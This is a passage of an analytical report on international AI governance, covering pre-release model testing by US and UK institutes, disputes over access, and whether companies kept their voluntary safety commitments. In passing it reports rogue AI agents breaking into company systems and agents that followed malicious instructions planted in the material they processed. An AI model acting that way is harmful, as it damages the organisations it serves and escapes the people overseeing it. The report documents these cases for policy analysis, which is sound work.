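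The White House finalised the framework in early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

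By then the centre was on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), it received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking for an explanation.

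Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story, that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration also planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House to report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics feared that politicians would soften findings that embarrassed the industry, while others hoped that the centre would gain influence and money, and both could happen. The end of publication is the more immediate loss for anyone outside the American government.

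### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, attributes the request to Cairncross's office. An unnamed official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems first, and justified the policy partly by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

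Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the British institute, explaining that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. But a tester without access to a leading model cannot easily compare that model with the others.

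Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counted the affair as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That description may assign the company too much responsibility. The White House had only made a request, which Anthropic could in theory have refused, but the same administration had forced it to take two models offline in June. Anthropic therefore had good reason to treat the request as close to an order. It is unclear whether the request came before Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1.

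The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position within weeks. American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without falling out with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, which left the Telegraph as the only source for the news.

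The dispute showed that the British institute needs the developer's consent and, in practice, the tolerance of the developer's government. Clegg had told Politico in 2024 that Meta would deal mainly with the institute in its home country. Two years later, the US government briefly imposed a similar order of priority on Meta's competitors.

### Embedded evaluators

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed closer scrutiny, with outside evaluators embedded in the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who visit for a few weeks see a nearly finished model, but embedded evaluators could also follow its training and see how staff use it before anyone outside the company knows about it, the stage at which some of the rogue agents of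 2026 did their damage.

These pledges are unilateral promises by companies, not agreements with governments. An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer might hesitate to criticise it, and one who cannot speak publicly may have no more influence than an employee. ABC News noted that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the outside audits in the White House Accord, which raises a similar doubt about them. A government institute is at least not paid by the developer, even if it depends on the developer for access.

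### Terms that remain unpublished

NIST announced the American agreements of 2024 and 2026 without publishing their full text. The August 2026 framework is also secret, and the British institute has not published the detailed terms on which it tests particular models. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the five American developers have agreed to, or know whether one negotiated easier terms than the others.

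Several of the undisclosed terms matter to other countries. Outsiders do not know how many days of access each company must give, whether it can veto a report or remove passages from it, how much notice it must give before leaving the arrangement, or when an institute may share a finding with a foreign government. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company could train its model to pass a test it had seen, and a detailed report on how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But these risks are reasons to withhold the tests and some of the results, not how long a test lasts or who approves the report.

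### Agreements across borders

An agreement between the American centre and OpenAI is a domestic arrangement, even though people all over the world use OpenAI's models. It becomes international when its results cross a border, as in the joint tests of 2024. The British institute's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic are international from the start, because a government deals directly with a foreign company. Anthropic made another such arrangement in October 2025, when it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI safety institute.

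Two governments can also cooperate on testing without any company signing. At Bletchley Park, Singapore agreed that its media and technology regulator would work with the British institute to build tools for evaluating frontier models. Such a partnership can give a smaller country skills and methods, but not a model to test. An institute can share only what its terms with the developer allow, and the American order of June 2026 provides for nondisclosure requirements.

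A government without an agreement can still test models that are on the market. Norway, for example, could buy access to a new American model on the day of its release and test it as any other customer could. But its evaluators would normally have to work with the safeguards in place, and they would learn of a danger only when everyone else was already exposed to it. The developer could also close their account if the tests broke its terms of use. The US government's order of June 2026 would have kept them from testing Anthropic's most advanced models at all.

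Government institutes can test models with published weights without the developer's help. In September 2025 the American centre downloaded the weights of three models from China's DeepSeek and evaluated them on its own computers. It found that agents built on the most secure of the three were about 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed. Because the centre was assessing a foreign competitor, there is reason for another institute to repeat the work, and any institute with enough computing power can do so. Nobody could check the centre's evaluations of unreleased American models this way, because the weights of those models are not public.

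A government can ask questions, read what the developer publishes, or make access a condition of selling in its market. The European Union has given itself legal power to demand access to models, but few countries have a market large enough to make a developer accept such a condition. The 22 leaders who issued the September 2026 call wanted mandatory testing before release and, as Hindustan Times reported, access to "trusted evaluation capabilities" for countries in every region. The leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa were among those who supported the call. A shared institute could spare each of these countries the cost of building its own, but it would still need developers to give it access to their models.

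## Whether companies have kept what they signed

Researchers, campaigners and journalists have been checking AI companies' promises to governments since the White House obtained the first large set in July 2023, mostly to see whether the companies kept them. It is harder to find out whether a company's conduct reduced any risk, or whether it would have acted the same way without signing, since a company may promise only what it already does.

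### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

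Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to its weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

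The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not mean that companies broke about half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence of it. It might have had a good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of how it guards its weights could help someone steal them.

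High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many earned the points automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight that made them averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety charity, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

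Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored any points for sharing information with government, because of their testing memoranda with the American institute.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, the first group's higher scores are weak evidence of the effect of signing.

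### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks that Japan began at that year's Hiroshima summit. Its 11 points largely overlap with the White House commitments. Companies did not sign it in the same way, as Wang and colleagues note, but some critics treat it as a promise. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that companies had pledged in 2024 to comply with it.

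The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but they describe their own practices, and the OECD does not audit or grade them. The reports are therefore good evidence that a company answered the questions and much weaker evidence that it does what it describes.

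### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The easiest Seoul commitment to check was the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, included frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from around that time. Ten were from the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was a draft. The eleventh was from Magic, which joined later.

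Seven signatories had published no such document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. At least the original signatories in this group had promised to publish a document focused on severe risks by a set date and did not do so.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most of the original sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. METR listed Meta and xAI because each had published a document, and it warned readers not to take a listing as an endorsement.

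By December 2025 Nvidia had also published a framework, bringing the total to twelve. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. These are the main parts of the promise to stop, and only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had written down all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A framework without a capability threshold does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds in other ways.

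### What proof of a breach would take

It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken the promise to stop than whether it has written it down. Suppose a company's framework treats it as intolerable for a model to "significantly help" someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The company then releases a model and announces that the risk is below this threshold. To show that it broke its Seoul promise to withhold such a model, an outsider would need to know five things:

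1. **What the threshold meant on the day of the decision.** Imagine that in the company's own trial, novices using the model complete 50% of the laboratory steps, against 30% for novices with only a search engine. Nobody can tell whether those 20 points are "significant" unless the company settled the matter beforehand.
2. **What the model can do without safeguards.** Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is, and only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR studied cover how to draw out a model's full abilities.
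3. **How much risk the safeguards leave.** If a filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, the danger depends on how many people try, and on how often one person can try again before the company notices.
4. **That no other safeguard would have worked.** The company could answer that a better filter was only a month away.
5. **That the company carried on anyway.** Training takes place in private, so the outsider would need the dates of internal decisions.

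The company holds nearly all of this information. A government institute might learn what the model can do, and perhaps how well the filter works, but it might not know what managers decided, and it might not publish its results. An employee could disclose the rest, at some risk to their career.

The wording that the UK government published also makes compliance harder to judge. Companies promised processes under which they continue only "if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. A company that honestly misjudged the risk could therefore say that it had followed its process, even if the model later proved dangerous. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not say that outsiders should be able to do so.

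### The complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro

British parliamentarians tested the Seoul promises on disclosure in 2025. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a safety report, claiming that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Within days it opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) when the production version launched.

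The card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety, according to Time magazine. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with specific results, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. Earlier that month, Fortune had reported that Google would not tell it whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, although the British institute had received earlier versions of Gemini.

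On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust", relying mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which covers disclosing the role of outsiders in assessing a model. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

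"We're fulfilling our public commitments," a Google spokesperson told Time, adding that the British institute and other outsiders had tested the model. Google now named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had given the institute the model only after release, so the institute's findings could not have affected the decision to launch.

The parliamentarians' case was strongest on paragraph VIII. Google did not name its testers for five months, even when reporters asked. The paragraph sets no deadline, so Google could call its answer late but sufficient, though a promise of transparency is worth little if a company can take as long as it likes to keep it. The dispute over the safety report depends on what "deploying" means. The Seoul text does not define the word, but it is hard to see how a model open to hundreds of millions of people had not been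 deployed.

They had a weaker case on access for the British institute. The companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was Google, which is based in California. Although Britain had announced the promise, it gained no right to see the model.

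OpenAI and Meta had records similar to Google's. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, adds that OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because, OpenAI argued, it was "not a frontier model", and that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so OpenAI's argument would be a complete defence, but the company itself decides which of its models qualify.

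### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers generally took this to mean that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the pledge.

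Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. An executive told Time, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

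Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it has contained the risk as well as they have. It has not promised to wait if several companies are equally advanced and one is careless, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

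In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge was therefore always weaker than many people thought, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that misunderstanding.

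They also found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. It gave up future commitments, including one to protect its weights against theft by the most capable states, which it turned into a recommendation for the industry. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. Williams and Freund had at first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. Under the old policy, they noted, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They still worried that Anthropic would largely assess itself and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the reports.

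The case for honesty is persuasive, but it does little to help a government that relied on the pledge. If a company withdraws a promise because it may soon become hard to keep, the promise was mostly useful while it required little of the company.

The change is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to withhold a dangerous model, which made no exception for when competitors are careless. The Seoul text lets companies change how they meet their commitments if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But the text does not clearly let companies make the commitment itself depend on what competitors do. If it does not, the new policy falls short of the Seoul text. No outsider has shown that Anthropic released a model that the text would have forbidden.

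Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, so anyone alleging a breach would first have to work out which version applied when the company made the disputed decision.

### Grades from outside reviewers

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain danger levels. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do.

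The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. The table gives the overall grades and those in two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers whether a company is prepared to keep control of far more capable systems.

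| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | F | F | F |

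OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower overall grades than in the winter 2025 edition, while Meta received a higher one. Mistral had no earlier grade.

The reviewers graded companies on good practice as they saw it, not on whether they had kept their promises, so a company could fully keep a weak promise and still fail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework.

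### Whether signing changed anything

The dates when companies published their frameworks give a little evidence about the effect of signing at Seoul. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. OpenAI had one by the end of that year. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. Because these dates fall so close to the deadline, Seoul probably led some companies to write a framework, or at least to finish it sooner.

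It is less clear that signing improved companies' safety frameworks. In the July 2026 index, Z.ai, which signed at Seoul, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D- for their frameworks. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F. Four companies are far too few to prove that signing has no effect, but the signatories with better grades may have been more careful before they signed. Comparisons will get harder because California and the European Union now have their own rules on safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one may be doing so to obey the law.

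Publicity may also influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now took part. He has an interest in saying so, but five companies did voluntarily answer the survey's questions. This is some evidence that they care about their grades, but not that they have changed how they build models.

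None of these studies measured whether the companies' conduct reduced risk. The harms are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count the disasters that a safety framework prevented. Publishing a document makes a model safer only if somebody acts on what it contains, so a company could publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model. If Google's account is right, it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and the missing report kept information from the public but did not make the model more dangerous.

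Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge implies that keeping a promise to pause could increase the overall danger. Whether it would depends on how others respond. Rivals might speed up to take Anthropic's customers, or governments might take the pause as a warning and step in. No frontier developer has yet paused long enough, while its rivals continued, to show which is more likely.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by measuring safeguards directly. They could record how long skilled attackers need to get past a company's filters before and after it makes a commitment, and compare the change with the change at companies that made no commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company report, six months after making a commitment, what it has done about each part and what it changed because of the commitment. This is meant to separate the effect of signing from what the company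 had already planned.

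## The argument that companies must be included because they hold the systems

The case for making AI companies parties to international agreements is mostly practical. In *The AI Power Paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) wrote that the companies "should be parties to international summits and signatories to any agreements on AI". Bremmer runs a political-risk consultancy. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was then chief executive of Inflection AI, so he was asking to include companies like his own. They repeated the proposal that December in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), a short article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, and warned that any system of rules would fail from the start if it left out those with so much control.

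The argument has four premises. Companies decide which models to build and release. They have information that rule-makers need. They can agree on a text in months, while a treaty takes years. And the leading states will not make a binding treaty on AI soon. Many people accept some of these premises without concluding that companies should sign.

### Who makes the decisions

Companies build nearly all the leading models. By 2022, Chesterman reports in *Silicon Sovereigns*, industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI Index. In 2021, industry's models had on average 29 times as many parameters (roughly, weights) as those from universities. The American government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI that year, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of people who finish a doctorate in AI now go into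 industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago.

These figures compare companies with universities, so they are weaker evidence about governments than they seem. A government that has never trained a frontier model can still forbid a company from releasing one.

GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* recounts how Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his satellite internet coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces. He feared escalation, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Musk could make that decision because he controlled the system. But the episode is at least as good a reason to put such owners under stricter laws as to invite them to sign declarations.

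Chesterman finds further evidence in the Global Digital Compact, in which states made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" companies. He takes the weaker verb as a sign of how hard it is to hold the private sector to norms that states have adopted. But a government that keeps its promise about legislation will bind its companies by statute, and the states could have promised stricter statutes, so the weaker verb may reflect a lack of will more than a lack of power.

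Governments with enough will have overruled technology companies. Between 2020 and 2023 China purged its technology industry, which according to Chesterman wiped trillions of dollars off share values and ended with Alibaba split into six parts. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that China has made its technology companies part of the fabric of the state, and they limit their claim about corporate control to the rest of the world. This is a large exception. If Beijing controls Zhipu, Zhipu can keep the commitments it signed at Seoul only as far as Beijing allows.

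Governments elsewhere also control things that developers need. According to Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, American export controls on chips seem to have held back China's frontier developers, although smugglers have got around them and China is building its own chip industry in response. Large data centres need permits, and Ball supports a proposal to relax federal permitting for developers that accept strict cybersecurity rules. A government can also close its market to a product. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) says states are responding to technology companies' power with digital sovereignty schemes, though they still rely on data, computing and talent from abroad.

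States also control who takes part in diplomacy. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments set the agenda, negotiate the text and lead its implementation, while companies are mostly consulted at an early stage. The Dutch government had already prepared and negotiated the joint text for a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague before the more than 2,000 delegates, some of them from industry, arrived. During the Council of Europe's treaty talks, the United States had observers excluded from the most sensitive negotiations because it did not want its positions made public.

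Natorski's conclusion that states are in charge of multilateralism follows partly from his definition of it as coordination among three or more states. His evidence also ends in mid-2025, before governments and companies signed the Paris Call together. His examples are still persuasive, because companies had been invited into several of these processes and governments kept the final decisions.

Companies make most of the everyday decisions about frontier models, but their own governments can overrule them. Norway and Canada have far less power over a developer in California than the US government does, so for governments like theirs, the premise that companies control the systems is close to true.

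### Who has the information

Bremmer and Suleyman argue that only developers understand most of what they are creating, because they guard their algorithms and computing power closely. Ball adds that a regulator who knows much less than the companies will find it hard not to defer to them.

Rules can fail to cover the systems they are meant for when officials fall behind the technology. Several laws and proposals identified frontier models by a fixed threshold, often the amount of computing power used in training. Developers then began to produce reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. A company willing to share what it knew from developing one could have warned the people drafting the rules.

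However, a government can obtain a company's information without making the company a party to an international agreement. It can require disclosure by law, hire people who have worked in the industry, or make a testing agreement with the company, as the British and American governments have done. Ball doubts that governments can keep up with the technology, but he accepts that both countries' institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable experts.

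Signing an agreement also does not make a company candid. The developers promised in Paris to disclose their models' known risks, but they still choose how hard to look for risks and how much detail to give. An inspector with a legal right to see the test results would learn more than a fellow signatory would.

The companies sometimes cannot easily share what they know even with each other, because competitors who exchange sensitive information may break competition law. Ball argues that they need a trusted intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, which did not require any government to make the companies parties to a governance arrangement.

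### How long agreements take

The claim about speed is easy to check. The starting points in this table are approximate because officials often prepare before formal talks begin.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Starting point | Agreed | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Companies and unions | Factory collapse, April 2013 | May 2013 | Yes, as a contract |
| Christchurch Call | Governments and companies | Attack, March 2019 | May 2019 | No |
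| Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Summit announced, June 2023 | November 2023 | No |
| Seoul commitments | Companies | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | May 2024 | No |
| Outer Space Treaty | States | Full drafts, June 1966 | January 1967; in force October 1967 | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | States | Negotiations, December 1986 | September 1987; in force January 1989 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | Yes, as EU law |
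| Council of Europe AI treaty | States | Negotiations, 2022 | Opened for signature September 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify |
| Autonomous weapons talks | States | First expert meetings, 2014 | No treaty by October 2026 | Not applicable |

The companies' texts each took about six months or less. Binding agreements between states usually took longer, and the talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for twelve years without a treaty. But the Outer Space Treaty took only seven months from full drafts to signature, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War.

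The table also suggests that the companies' texts were quick to produce because they are not binding, rather than because companies took part. Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which is also non-binding, about as quickly without any company. Ten governments and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, another non-binding text, on the same day as the companies' commitments. A government in a hurry can therefore get a soft-law text from other governments just as fast.

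The Bangladesh Accord is the exception. Companies began signing this binding contract within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, but they were under public pressure that no AI developer has yet faced.

A text agreed quickly can still be useful as a first step. Chesterman notes that human rights law grew in part from a deliberate choice to start with commitments that many states could accept, even if the obligations were shallow. But companies can sign quickly and still be slow to deliver, as when several of the Seoul companies missed their own deadline for publishing a safety framework.

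### The missing treaty

The prospects for a binding agreement among the leading states are poor. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes treaty-making as painstaking and says it will be "impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". It predicts a patchwork of institutions instead, some of which would include technology companies as formal members alongside governments. Ball sees "currently no path" to a global system of oversight, mainly because the United States and China are rivals in many areas.

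The United States and China have cooperated somewhat at the United Nations. Each promoted a resolution on AI in 2024, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. But Natorski reports that the resolutions led to two separate groups of supporters, one led by the United States with around 70 countries and one led by China with around 80. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Chesterman observes, the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits on them. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China will be among the last to accept limits.

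All of this is a forecast, and a serious accident could change it within weeks. A more awkward problem for the argument is that whatever prevents a treaty can also undermine a company's promise, because a government that sees AI as a race may not let its companies honour commitments to foreigners. For example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers, though the request reportedly lasted only weeks.

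A smaller group of states could also make its own treaty and use what it controls as leverage, so company signatures are not the only alternative to a treaty between the great powers. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU has a market that few developers would willingly give up.

Ball proposes private governance instead, arguing that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do. His plan relies on private regulators independent of the industry, not on companies signing international agreements. A legislature would set up a commission to license these regulators. A developer could choose to be certified by one, and in return it would be protected from most lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. If a regulator was negligent, the commission could revoke its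 licence, and every company it had certified would lose that protection.

Developers are regulated under this scheme and don't write its rules. The authority comes from a national legislature, and Ball wants the scheme to work at home before other countries copy it. His plan is better evidence that a government can offer companies something valuable in return for closer supervision than it is evidence that companies should sit beside governments at a summit.

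### From cooperation to signature

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that governments should consult AI companies and find ways to secure their cooperation. To show that the companies should be parties, the argument also needs the premise that a company signing the arrangement itself would achieve something that consultation, contracts and domestic law cannot.

Bremmer and Suleyman skip this step when they warn against "excluding" the companies. The word could mean keeping them out of the discussions, which would probably produce bad rules. It could also mean leaving their names off the final text, which would not obviously do harm if officials had listened to them beforehand.

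Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to resemble the work of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, which look for threats to the world's financial system. The members of those three bodies are states, central banks and other public authorities, even though commercial banks hold the money, make the risky decisions and know far more about their loans than any supervisor. Commercial banks can comment on draft standards, which national supervisors then apply to them, but they are not members. If AI companies had to be members because they hold the systems, the same reasoning would require banks to be members of these financial bodies, which have worked without them.

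Bremmer and Suleyman write that companies should not have the same rights and privileges as states, because states act on behalf of their citizens. They also consider voluntary pledges, including one made by Suleyman's own company, no substitute for binding law. Their proposal leaves open what obligations a company would have as a signatory and whether it could block changes to the agreement.

One possible missing premise is that companies obey rules more willingly when they have agreed to them, much as Erdélyi and Goldsmith feared that people left out of negotiations would resist the result at home. This is plausible, but a company can feel that it had a fair hearing without signing, and the record of what companies did after signing is too mixed to show whether signing makes them more willing to comply. A stronger version of the argument is that governments such as Finland's have no authority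 over training runs in California, so even an unenforceable promise from the developer is a gain for them.

### The Montreal Protocol as a test

No company was a party to the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, although it depended heavily on industry. In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. DuPont alone made about a quarter of them. The companies decided how much to produce, and they knew better than any government how soon they could make substitutes and at what cost. Two of the premises about AI developers were therefore also true of CFC producers.

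American CFC producers resisted regulation for years. In September 1986, shortly before the treaty talks began, their main lobby group said it would accept international limits on the growth of production, and DuPont also supported limits. They had a commercial reason, since US rules alone would not have bound their foreign competitors. States adopted the protocol a year later. In March 1988, after new scientific evidence of damage to the ozone layer, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Engineers from industry later served on the expert panels that told governments which uses of the chemicals could end and when.

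Governments can therefore successfully regulate a dangerous product by treaty without the signature of the company that controls it and knows the most about it. The producers even had reason to prefer a treaty, because it can bind their competitors as well, which a company's own promise can't do. Anthropic made a similar complaint about unilateral promises when it dropped its pledge to pause.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol has limits. Officials could count tonnes of CFCs, but they have no equally simple way to tell whether an AI model is dangerous. The chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes, while an AI developer that holds back a model may have nothing to sell in its place. Most importantly, the countries with the largest producers were willing to negotiate. Montreal shows that company signatures are unnecessary when the leading states are ready to act, but not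 what other governments should do when those states are unwilling. The case for company signatures on AI therefore depends heavily on the absence of a treaty.

### Two imagined pacts

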